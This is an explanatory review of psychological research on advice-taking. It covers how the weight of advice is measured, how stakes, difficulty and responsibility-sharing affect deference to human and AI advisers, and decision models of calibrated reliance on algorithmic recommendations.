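# Deferring to advice when errors are costly, and what it means for reliance on AI advice

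## What is advice-taking, and how is reliance measured?

Advice-taking means using someone else's opinion to form one's own judgment. Psychologists study it because people seldom make important judgments alone. A manager asks a colleague about a sales forecast, a patient wants a second diagnosis, and many people now put such questions to an AI system. The person who receives the advice and makes the final judgment is the decision maker (many papers say "judge"). Researchers study how far decision makers move towards the advice, why they move, and whether their judgments improve as a result.

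A general practitioner sees a patient whose symptoms could indicate bowel cancer or something much more common. From experience, she thinks about 10 in 100 such patients have the disease. A risk calculator estimates 30 in 100. She can keep her estimate, adopt the calculator's or choose a figure in between, and her final figure will affect whether the patient gets an urgent referral. Missing a cancer is a serious error. Does that make her rely more on the calculator, and if so, is that a good thing?

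The answer to the second question depends partly on why she uses the calculator. She may rely on it because it is probably more accurate than she is. She may also want to share responsibility, since a mistake is easier to bear, or to defend, if the calculator made it too. The psychologists Harvey and Fischer suggested this second motive in 1997, after experienced participants in their experiment took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Both motives move her estimate in the same direction, but only the first depends on the quality of the advice. Measuring how much advice she takes therefore does not show whether she is shifting blame or whether her reliance matches the quality of the advice.

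### The standard experiment

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) studied 157 general practitioners. Each doctor read short descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients, in two sessions of ten. For each patient, the doctor estimated how many out of 100 such people were likely to have colorectal cancer. The doctor then saw the description again with an estimate from QCancer, a calculator available in the software of British practices, and gave a final figure. Doctors who wanted to keep their first figure had to enter it again, so that they wouldn't keep it just to save effort.

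In most experiments on advice, participants make a first estimate, receive advice, and then give a final estimate. This setup is called the judge-advisor system. Without the first estimate, researchers could not tell whether a participant followed the advice or already had the same answer. The task can be almost any question with a numerical answer, such as the year the Suez Canal opened or the distance between two cities.

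From the three numbers researchers compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a decision maker first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 units between her estimate and the advice, so the weight is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. Any movement towards the advice, up to full adoption, counts as deference. The doctors' mean weight was 0.54, which would move the doctor in the opening case from 10 to about 21.

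The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. Pálfi and colleagues had to drop 7% of their responses for that reason. When the two are very close, a trivial change in the estimate produces a very large weight. Some people also move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight, or overshoot it, which gives a weight above 1. Researchers usually set these weights to 0 and 1 respectively, but this makes a person who moved away from the advice look the same as one who ignored it.

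These measurement choices can affect the result considerably. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which 69 participants received advice from a human expert in some rounds. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts gave 0.55. The conventional ratio gave 0.44, leaving out cases where the forecast and advice were less than five units apart and cutting off the extremes. Two papers can therefore report different weights for much the same behaviour, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

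### What an average weight can hide

A mean weight of 0.3 may not mean that anyone adjusts slightly toward the advice each time. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright the other 30% also has a mean weight of 0.3, without ever averaging the advice with their own estimate.

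Real data often look more like this mixture than like steady adjustment. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) revisits four experiments by Soll and Larrick, in which decision makers chose one of the two estimates close to half of the time. They took the plain average in about 20% of cases and blended the estimates unequally in the remaining 30% or so. The doctors chose one estimate even more often, keeping their own in 29% of their answers and adopting the calculator's in 27%. Only 12% of their answers landed near the middle, so the mean of 0.54 describes a fairly rare response.

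The mixture is not universal. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of orange and blue in a moving display, with a recommendation from a machine and feedback after every round. A simple averaging rule fitted most participants best. Himmelstein (2022) builds both possibilities into one model. A decision maker first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with some probability. If she compromises, another quantity determines how far she moves towards the advice.

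The distinction between compromising with advice and adopting it outright matters when errors are costly. If higher stakes raise the mean weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.6, everyone may be moving twice as far toward the advice, or twice as many people may be adopting it outright. When the advice is badly wrong, people who adopt it take on all of its error instead of the part they would take on by compromising.

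### How much weight people usually give

The common finding is that people give advice too little weight. The benchmark behind "too little" is 0.5, and it comes from statistics. If two people are equally good at a task and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the average of their two estimates has half the error variance of either one. A decision maker who knows nothing about her adviser except that he comes from the same pool of people as she does should therefore meet him halfway. (With an adviser who is better or worse than she is, the best weight moves up or down accordingly.)

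Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. They then grouped the results by whether what participants had heard about the adviser suggested good advice (an expert, or the average of many earlier answers), was neutral ("another participant"), or suggested poor advice (a novice).

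| What participants heard about the adviser | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|
| Suggested good advice | 48% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Suggested poor advice | 32% |

People respond more strongly to an expert label, which adds eleven points to the neutral figure, than to a novice label, which takes off five. In their discussion, Bailey and colleagues treat neutral and poor as equivalent, although their regression finds a small difference between them (p = 0.037). They attribute the similarity to risk aversion. On their account, people give more weight to the danger that an unknown adviser is wrong than to the chance that he is right, so they rely on him little more than on a bad one.

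The true averages may be lower still. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with small weights had gone unpublished, and counting negative weights as zero raises every average. When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

Pálfi and colleagues list three explanations from the literature for why people hold back from following advice, which can all be true at once: people stay too close to their first estimate, they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and they overrate themselves. The doctors' answers suggest that confidence plays a role, since those who gave a narrow range around their first estimate moved less toward the advice.

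Bailey and colleagues conclude that an adviser's perceived accuracy predicted the weight people gave the advice, but actual accuracy did not. The finding about perceived accuracy is solid. The finding about actual accuracy is weaker, because they could establish it for only 35% of their results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors. People can learn how good an adviser is if they get feedback. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants saw the correct answers as they went along. Participants with a poor adviser gave his advice a weight of 0.26, and those with a good one gave it 0.52. Many experiments offer no such feedback, so participants have only a label by which to judge the adviser.

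Rader, Larrick and Soll (2017) conclude in their review, *Advice as a form of social influence*, that people generally become more accurate by using advice, though less so than they could. The doctors gave QCancer's advice a mean weight of 0.54, but this does not show that they were an exception to the underweighting. One half is the right weight for advice from an equal, and QCancer may have been more accurate than the doctors, since it had distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time in a validation study. Whether 0.54 was too much or too little depends on how accurate the doctors were by comparison.

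### When the answer is yes or no

Many decisions, such as whether a doctor refers a patient, have no middle ground. In these cases researchers count right and wrong answers, and the central terms are overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice).

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure the two errors with two rates that many AI studies now use. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after getting right advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice. Both rates run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score.

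An invented example shows how the rates work. A doctor decides on 100 referrals, first alone and then with advice from an AI system.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | Keeps the right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 18, refuses in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7, gives way in 3 |

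She switches to right advice in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and keeps a right answer against wrong advice in 7 of 10 (70%). The 12 cases where she rejects right advice are underreliance, and the 3 where she gives up a right answer for wrong advice are overreliance. She would have been right 64 times alone and is right 79 times with the advice.

The AI system gets 84 right by itself, which is more than she gets right with its advice. If she had followed it every time, her two rates would have been 100% and 0%, and her patients would have been better off. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make up for the right advice she turned down. More generally, Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI system's errors have no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow its advice when it is better than the person on average, and never when it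 is worse. Calibrated reliance, in this sense, means following advice only when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. It allows for some overreliance in individual cases, because even the best policy will sometimes lead a person to follow wrong advice.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it in about 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The researchers interpreted the 30% as serious underreliance, which it is by the definition. But ignoring the advice was not a bad policy, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong half of the time, and participants alone were right in about 55% of cases.

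Definitions also vary between studies. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with AI advice. Ten used the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older count that ignores the person's first answer and treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. For the invented doctor, the older count adds the 6 cases in which she and the system made the same mistake. The same answers therefore give an overreliance rate of 9 out of 16 (56%) under the older method and 3 out of 10 (30%) under the newer one.

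Some experiments show participants the advice from the start and never collect a first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles such data with a comparison group that works without AI. If 40% of that group disagree with the system on a case, but only 10% of the people who saw its advice do, then the advice changed the answers of three quarters of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. This estimate is for the group and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

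### Three meanings of "stakes"

Stakes are the cost of an error, and everything turns on who bears it. Experiments use the word in at least three ways.

The simplest way to give participants a stake in their answers is to pay them for accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed 5.83 euros, so a perfect score on all 16 reviews was worth 1.92 euros. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded accuracy and compared participants with and without stakes. Payment gives people a reason to try harder, but it doesn't make them answerable to anyone else. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, payment for accuracy predicted the weight of advice when considered alone, but not after they controlled for perceived quality and the type of question. Comparing paid with unpaid accuracy across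 different studies is a crude test, and it doesn't show how large sums would affect reliance.

An error can also harm other people. Doctors normally face this risk, and an experimenter can create a mild version of it by letting a wrong answer cut a stranger's pay. The decision maker can then feel guilty and be blamed, because they are responsible for someone else's loss. If people take advice to share responsibility, we would most expect them to do so in these situations.

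Often, though, the stakes are hypothetical. Participants read about a cancer patient or a criminal defendant, but their answers affect no one. Those answers may show how participants think people should act when much is at stake, which can differ from how they would act themselves. Of the 22 AI experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay participants, who do not make such decisions for a living.

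The study of general practitioners is hard to classify as high-stakes or low-stakes. Pálfi and colleagues describe the outcomes as highly important, in contrast to the quiz questions of earlier research. The participants were professionals, and several praised the descriptions as realistic. But the patients were hypothetical, and every doctor received £60 regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The high weight of 0.54 may partly reflect the seriousness of cancer, but it may equally reflect the validated calculator or doctors' habit of using such tools. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the consequences of an error while keeping the doctor, the question and the calculator the same.

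## Do people take more human advice when a judgment matters more?

In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer reported an experiment that varied the importance of judgments within a single task. Participants first practised the task, with a low, medium or high level of training. In the test session, they no longer got feedback on their judgments but could use advice. The advisers also differed in experience, so a well-trained participant sometimes got advice from a novice.

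Harvey and Fischer concluded that people are reluctant to reject help completely, because experienced participants took some advice even from novices. Participants at every level of training took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and the wider the gap, the more they took, as one would expect of people trying to be accurate. Importance made a difference only for experienced participants, who took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer interpreted this as sharing responsibility when an error carried a high risk. Their model therefore includes three motives for taking advice: accepting help, improving judgment and sharing responsibility.

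Only subscribers can read the full article by Harvey and Fischer. The public abstract does not give the number of participants, how some judgments were made more important than others, or the weights behind "about twice as much". Without those weights, readers can't tell whether participants relied on advice too little or too much when a judgment was important. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 would still leave the weight too low for an adviser as good as the participant, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would make it far too high.

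### Other explanations for the doubling

Harvey and Fischer wrote cautiously that experienced participants "appeared to be sharing responsibility". They inferred this motive from how much advice people took. The abstract mentions no measure of responsibility, such as a question about blame or regret, and no requirement that participants justify their answers to anyone.

Extra care could produce the same result. For example, a hospital manager might forecast next month's demand for printer paper and for a blood product, and get a colleague's forecast for each. She glances at the colleague's figure for paper and keeps her own. For the blood product, she asks herself why the two figures differ, realises that she forgot a public holiday, and moves towards the colleague's figure. She takes more advice on the important forecast, but may never have thought about who would be blamed for a mistake.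 On this account, people mostly neglect advice when little depends on the answer, and the doubling is due as much to that neglect as to any special behaviour on important judgments.

People may also take more advice on important judgments because the importance makes them less sure of their first answer. Less confident people take more advice, a link that Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) describe as well established in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. This doubt is about whether the answer is right, and it would affect even someone who worked alone and answered to no one.

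Only experienced participants took more advice on important judgments, although novices have as much reason to want to share responsibility for a costly mistake. Harvey and Fischer's explanation, that people need experience to tell important judgments from unimportant ones, is plausible. But novices may also have relied on their advisers for almost everything, which would have left less room for an increase on the important judgments.

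Responsibility and care lead to somewhat different predictions. If people are being careful, they should give more weight mainly to good advisers when a judgment matters more. If they want to share responsibility, they should also give more weight to mediocre advisers, as long as the adviser can take part of the blame. These predictions overlap because an expert also makes a better excuse than a novice. A cleaner experiment would keep the importance of the judgment fixed and change only whether the decision maker could be blamed for an error.

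### Later tests of importance

Only three papers appear to directly compare how much human advice people take at different levels of importance: Harvey and Fischer's 1997 paper, a 2017 paper with two experiments, and a 2024 analysis of a television game show. Neither later paper repeats the 1997 experiment, although the index EconPapers lists 111 citations of Harvey and Fischer.

The review by Kämmer and colleagues gives a sense of how little attention the question has had. They examined 143 studies of advice in psychology and management, published between 2006 and 2020. Their tables of the main factors that affect seeking and using advice include the difficulty of the task and the price of the advice, but not the importance of the decision. In the typical laboratory study they describe, the only consequence for the decision maker is a small payment that depends on performance. (They left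 out applied research on medical, legal, financial and educational advice, so they may have missed relevant work in the fields where errors cost most.)

The 2017 experiments support the explanation based on care, that people attend more to good advice when a decision is important. In *Influence of event characteristics on assessing credibility and advice-taking*, Johnson and Johnson (2017) varied how critical and how urgent a decision was, and how credible the adviser was. Participants learned about the adviser from a résumé in one experiment and from a video in the other. The decision had a clearly right and a clearly wrong answer, and the researchers also measured how far participants considered the adviser's information. Participants were more likely to take advice when the decision was highly critical. Johnson and Johnson explain this by saying that participants were then more likely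 to consider information from highly credible advisers.

The result does not rule out responsibility sharing, which Johnson and Johnson do not appear to have measured. The managerial decisions were also hypothetical, as Kämmer and colleagues note, so errors had no real consequences. The effect of importance may not extend to every critical decision, because participants were less likely to take advice when a decision was urgent, and many critical decisions, such as those in an emergency department, are also urgent.

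### A game show with real money

In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) studied advice taking on *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a Norwegian game show. One contestant per episode answers odd numerical questions, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. To win a round, the contestant must come closer to the truth than the average answer of the viewers who play along in an app. The amount at stake rises each round, and the last round decides whether the contestant takes home the accumulated money, which averaged 46,490 kroner, about a month's pay in Norway. By comparison, students in a typical laboratory study, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, could earn a bonus of at most $4.50.

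The show resembles the standard experiment, except that contestants choose when to get advice. They can ask family or friends once, celebrities in the studio once, and once for the average answer of app users in their home town. Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed 49 contestants, who received advice on 147 judgments. In the four seasons with eight rounds, the share of the 39 contestants who asked for advice rose steeply:

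| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice | 0% | 3% | 10% | 38% | 26% | 54% | 85% | 85% |

Contestants were about two percentage points more likely to ask for advice for each additional 1,000 kroner at stake. Harder questions do not explain the increase, since contestants' first estimates missed by an average of 21% of the answer scale in the first three rounds and 20% in the last three.

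Stakes therefore probably explain when contestants asked for advice. But each contestant had only three requests, and anyone with a limited supply would save them for the rounds with the highest stakes. The table therefore cannot show that higher stakes would have made contestants ask for more advice if they could have asked in every round.

The size of the stakes made no visible difference to how closely contestants then followed the advice. The amount at stake in the final round ranged from 3,000 to 90,000 kroner, and the correlation between that amount and the weight of advice was 0.001. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 39 contestants. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.32, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The average weight was 0.54 in the first five rounds and 0.59 in the last, a much smaller increase than the doubling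 that Harvey and Fischer reported.

Contestants did follow advice closely overall, giving it a mean weight of 0.58, compared with 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. They adopted the advice outright 22% of the time, compared with 2% to 13% in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison. Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that contestants may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a risky answer. They also list other possible reasons. A contestant who dismissed advice from a friend in the studio could look ungrateful in front of a large audience, which averaged 663,000 people per episode in the fifth season. Advisers usually explained how they had reached their figure, which may have made it more convincing. The questions were also unusually uncertain. Nobody varied these features separately, so the high average weight cannot be attributed to the money.

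Contestants saved their advice for the rounds that mattered most, but it hardly improved their answers. They would have missed by about 22% of the scale whether they had ignored all the advice or adopted all of it. Contestants and advisers erred in the same direction in 117 of the 147 cases, so their errors rarely cancelled out.

### Paying for accuracy and paying for advice

Paying people for accuracy makes their errors slightly more costly. In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) cites two earlier studies in which people discounted advice less when they could earn such payments. But Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covers more evidence, found that these payments had no separate effect after controlling for other factors, even among studies with a neutrally described adviser.

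People may also pay for advice, but its price is separate from the cost of a mistake. Gino describes an experiment by Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal in which participants estimated the prices of backpacks and earned money for accuracy. They could share part of that reward with an expert adviser, either before or after the task. Participants who committed money to expert advice used it more, and their estimates were more accurate. Gino also describes an experiment by Patt, Bowles and Cash in which people used expert advice more when they had paid for it in advance. These experiments do not show whether the price alone matters, because payment may have made the expert seem more credible.

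Gino tried to remove this problem by drawing the advice from other participants, who on average knew no more than the people they advised. In her first experiment, 73 students estimated the dates of events in American history and earned 40 cents for each answer within ten years of the right one. Advice on a set of 15 questions was free in one phase and cost $4 in another. Across three experiments, participants gave more weight to advice they had paid for. Gino attributes this to the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep using something because they have already spent money on it.

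If the effect is real, it makes behavior outside the laboratory harder to interpret. A company that faces a costly decision often hires an expensive consultant. Its managers may then follow the consultant closely because of the fee, even if the importance of the decision has no effect of its own. However, Gino's results need independent confirmation, given what has since emerged about another of her papers on advice.

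### Hard judgments and important ones

That paper, which Gino wrote with Don Moore in 2007, is about difficulty, which researchers need to distinguish from importance. A judgment can be hard when a wrong answer does no harm, as in guessing the number of sweets in a jar, or easy when an error can kill, as in reading the blood group on a label before a transfusion. Many important decisions are also difficult, so people may take more advice on them because they don't know the answer, regardless of how serious an error would be.

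In two studies, Gino and Moore gave participants tasks such as estimating people's weight from photographs. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that the mean weight of advice in these studies was 0.41 and 0.39 on easy tasks and 0.52 and 0.54 on difficult ones. In Gino's later summary, people underweighted advice from equally informed advisers on easy tasks and overweighted it on hard ones. If a task is equally hard for both people, neither has a reason to defer to the other, so accuracy alone would not justify giving advice more weight on hard tasks.

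Moore himself wrote in November 2024 that he was unsure whether the paper's claims were true. He said that a replication had failed to confirm the findings and that he had never had access to the raw data, which he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a web page about the origin of the paper's data.

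The idea that people take more advice on hard tasks does not depend on this paper alone. Kämmer and colleagues cite four papers for it. Gino is an author of two of them. The other two are *No decision-maker is an Island* (Schrah, Dalal and Sniezek, 2006) and a 2020 paper by Ache and colleagues. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that people take more advice on difficult tasks because they feel less confident. Bailey and colleagues found that people move further towards advice on uncertain questions, which fits this explanation, but their category also includes matters of opinion, which need not be difficult. The effect of difficulty is therefore plausible but less secure than the reviews imply.

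In research on companies, a decision's difficulty is hard to separate from its stakes. Kämmer and colleagues report that managers and entrepreneurs seek more advice when they face greater uncertainty. An unpredictable market makes decisions harder and may also make mistakes more expensive. Researchers usually ask executives how often they sought advice, which does not show how far they followed it or whether difficulty or stakes led them to seek it.

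Difficulty could have contributed to the 1997 result as well. If the most important judgments in Harvey and Fischer's task were also the hardest, experienced participants might have taken more advice on them even if errors on all the judgments had been equally serious.

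## Should higher stakes change how much weight advice gets?

Higher stakes give a decision maker more reason to get the answer right, but they don't by themselves give her a reason to move closer to her adviser's answer. How far she should move depends on how accurate each of them is, which the stakes alone don't change. This has exceptions, some of which could produce a result like Harvey and Fischer's even if people had no wish to share responsibility.

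### The best weight on advice

Suppose a decision maker and her adviser each estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so knowing one person's error would not help anyone guess the other's. Error variance, the average squared distance from the truth, measures how accurate each person is. If the decision maker gives the advice a weight of w, her final estimate has this expected squared error:

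expected squared error = (1 − w)² × her variance + w² × the adviser's variance

As w grows, the first term shrinks because she relies less on her own figure, and the second grows because she takes on more of the adviser's error. The total is smallest when (1 − w) × her variance equals w × the adviser's variance. Solving for w gives the best weight, which Bednarik and Schultze reach by a slightly different route:

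best weight on advice = her variance ÷ (her variance + the adviser's variance)

If the decision maker and the adviser are equally accurate, the advice should get a weight of 0.5. If the decision maker's variance is three times the adviser's, the weight should be 0.75.

Suppose a decision maker is more accurate than her adviser, with an error variance of 100 against his 400. The best weight on his advice is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. His advice still deserves some weight because his errors partly cancel hers. The table shows her expected loss at several weights when each unit of squared error adds 1 to the loss and when it adds 50.

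| Weight on advice | Expected loss at a cost of 1 | Expected loss at a cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 6,250 |
| 1 | 400 | 20,000 |

The best weight is 0.2 in both columns, and it would be the same for any other factor, because multiplying every figure by the same positive number doesn't change which one is smallest. Higher stakes do make a wrong weight more harmful. If this decision maker raised her weight on the advice from 0.2 to 0.4 because the judgment was important, she would do no better than if she had ignored the advice.

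Independence is a strong assumption, because people who trained together or use the same data often make the same mistakes. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which applies this arithmetic to teams of humans and AI agents, notes that shared errors limit the gain from adding more members. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the two people's errors would lower the best weight from 0.2 to zero. The cost of an error still doesn't change the best weight.

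Stakes can still affect the weight indirectly, by changing how accurate people are. If the decision maker works harder on an important estimate and halves her variance to 50, the best weight on the same advice falls to 0.11. If pressure makes her as unreliable as her adviser, the best weight rises to 0.5. Someone who takes extra care over her own estimate therefore has reason to give advice less weight, but experienced participants did the opposite in 1997.

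### Good reasons to respond to stakes

Getting advice takes time or money, often the same amount however much depends on the answer. In the example, advice lowers the expected squared error by 20 units. If asking costs 100, it is worthwhile only when each unit of squared error costs more than 5. Below that point the decision maker should rely on herself, and above it she should ask and give the advice a weight of 0.2. Across many decisions, her average weight on advice would rise with the stakes because she would ask more often, even though she would give the advice she received the same weight of 0.2 each time.

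The contestants on the Norwegian game show behaved somewhat like this, since the stakes visibly affected when they asked for advice but not how closely they followed it.

Checking advice also has a cost. In the model in *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), consumers check a product recommendation when checking costs less than the loss they expect from a bad product. For example, if a recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost 100, the expected loss is 5, so a check that costs 20 is not worthwhile. If an error would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 50, and the same check is worthwhile. A person who checks can adopt good advice with more confidence and reject bad advice, so higher stakes may raise or lower the total amount of advice she takes, but they should make her more selective about which advice she relies on.

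Stakes also matter when they rise for one kind of error and not the other. A doctor who decides whether to refer a patient can make two mistakes: an unnecessary referral or a missed cancer. She minimises the expected cost by referring whenever the probability of cancer exceeds a threshold, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive as follows:

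threshold = cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed cancer)

If a missed cancer is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a 20% chance of cancer. Making both errors ten times as bad leaves the threshold at 20%, because it depends only on their ratio. But if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold falls to 5%.

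The general practitioner in the earlier example puts the risk at 10% and gives the calculator's estimate a weight of 0.54. If the calculator shows 30%, her estimate rises to about 21%, and she refers the patient whether her threshold is 20% or 5%. If it shows 3%, her estimate falls to about 6%, so she follows the reassuring advice at the 20% threshold but still refers the patient at the 5% threshold. She trusts the calculator equally in all these cases, but as a missed cancer becomes more serious and her threshold falls, she becomes more willing to act on warnings and less willing to accept reassurance. If the advice in an experiment always warned of danger, researchers could mistake this caution for greater deference.

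Caution can distort the measured weight of advice, too. Suppose a hospital manager expects to need 100 units of a blood product, and a colleague predicts 140. She gives the colleague's prediction a weight of 0.2, which raises her estimate to 108. Because a shortage is much worse than waste, she adds a reserve of 20 and orders 128. A researcher who treated the order as her final estimate would compute a weight of 0.7. If the colleague had predicted 60, the same reasoning would have led her to order 112, and the researcher would have computed a weight of −0.3.

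People usually give advice too little weight, and higher stakes may also help correct this. Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people would become more accurate by moving towards equal weighting. They seem to underweight advice because they have an estimate of their own to defend. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy.

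If importance makes such people pay more attention to advice, deferring more helps them up to a point. For two equally accurate people, each with an error variance of 100, raising the weight on advice from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the expected squared error from 68 to 52, but raising it further to 0.8 brings the error back to 68.

### How sharing blame changes the calculation

So far, the decision maker has borne the full loss from an error whether or not she followed advice. The next example drops that assumption. The example and its numbers are invented.

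A decision maker and her adviser disagree on a yes/no question, so exactly one of them is right. The adviser is right with probability p. If she overrides him and is wrong, she suffers a loss, c, in blame, guilt or penalties. If she follows him and he is wrong, she suffers only a share of that loss, s, because she can point to his advice. Following him also brings a fixed loss, a, for giving up her own view, which might be the effort of rethinking the question or the embarrassment of backing down.

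Overriding the adviser has an expected cost of p × c. Following him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × s × c + a. She is therefore better off following him if

c × [p − (1 − p) × s] > a

Suppose the adviser is right in 40% of the cases where they disagree. She bears half the cost of an error if she follows him (s = 0.5), and giving up her view costs 1. The expression in brackets is then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. When an error costs 5, the left side is 0.5, which is less than 1, so she overrides him. When an error costs 20, the left side is 2, so she follows him. Following him lowers her own expected cost from 8 to 7 but raises the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to 60%.

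Shared blame alone would not make her more deferential as the stakes rose. Without the fixed cost, the condition becomes p > (1 − p) × s, which does not depend on c. She would follow any adviser who was right more than a third of the time, whether an error cost 5 or 5 million. Higher stakes make her more deferential here because the fixed cost of giving up her view matters less as the cost of an error grows.

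The table shows how often an adviser must be right in disagreements before it pays her to follow him.

| Cost of an error | If she bears the full cost either way | If she bears half the cost after following advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% |
| 20 | 53% | 37% |
| 100 | 51% | 34% |

In both columns, she accepts worse advisers as errors become more costly. If she bears the full cost either way, the accuracy she requires falls towards 50%, the standard for calibrated reliance, which corrects her tendency to be too stubborn when stakes are low. If she can share the blame, the required accuracy falls below 50%, and she begins to follow advisers who are less likely to be right than she is.

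The example also depends on how people would actually assign blame. If they blamed her more for a mistake she made on someone's advice than for one she made alone, s would be greater than 1. She would then reject some advisers who were more likely to be right than she was.

### When errors against a recommendation hurt more

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a similar problem, decision makers bear the usual cost of an error if they followed the recommendation and a higher cost if they rejected it. In a yes/no disagreement with no fixed costs, this leads to the same choices as lowering the cost of errors made after following advice. For example, bearing half the usual cost after following advice has the same effect as bearing double the usual cost after rejecting it.

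In the model, a designer builds an algorithm that gives a recommendation to a decision maker. One example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial or release him. Jailing is the safe action, and releasing is risky because the defendant may commit a crime or fail to appear in court. The judge learns things in the courtroom that are not in the algorithm's data, and the algorithm draws on past cases that the judge has never seen. The judge and the designer agree on the cost of each error, and the judge understands exactly what a recommendation implies about the risk. They differ only in that the judge faces an extra personal penalty for an error made against the recommendation.

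A recommendation then gives the judge useful information about the defendant, but it also does harm by changing how much risk the judge will accept. Suppose jailing someone unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who then offends does 4, so that the judge should jail defendants whose risk is above 20%. If the algorithm recommends jail and a wrong release would bring the judge an extra penalty of 5, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%. A judge who has taken the recommendation into account and puts the risk at 15% will now jail the defendant, although release has the lower expected harm to society.

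McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow recommendations more and make decisions worse on average. With a very large penalty, people depart from a recommendation only when they are certain. The problem is greatest in uncertain cases, since someone who is sure of the answer isn't worried about making an error.

They illustrate the loss with a simple example. The decision maker sees only one random number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm sees another. The outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its number is above one half. If both kinds of error are equally serious, a decision maker without a recommendation is wrong 25% of the time. With a recommendation and no penalty for departing from it, she is wrong 12.5% of the time. If penalties for departing from either recommendation are so large that she almost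 always complies, she is wrong 25% of the time again and loses the whole benefit of combining their information.

A recommendation can even be worse than none. A doctor who would be right in 80% of cases alone will do worse with an algorithm that is right in 60% if the doctor is afraid to contradict it. This could not happen in the model without penalties, because a decision maker who interprets a recommendation correctly can ignore it when it adds nothing.

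McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such penalties might exist. One is institutional. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every assessment was positive. These pressures are often lopsided. A wrongly released defendant may cause an outcry, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Someone who rejects a recommendation may compare the outcome with what would have happened if she had followed it, and feel any shortfall as a loss.

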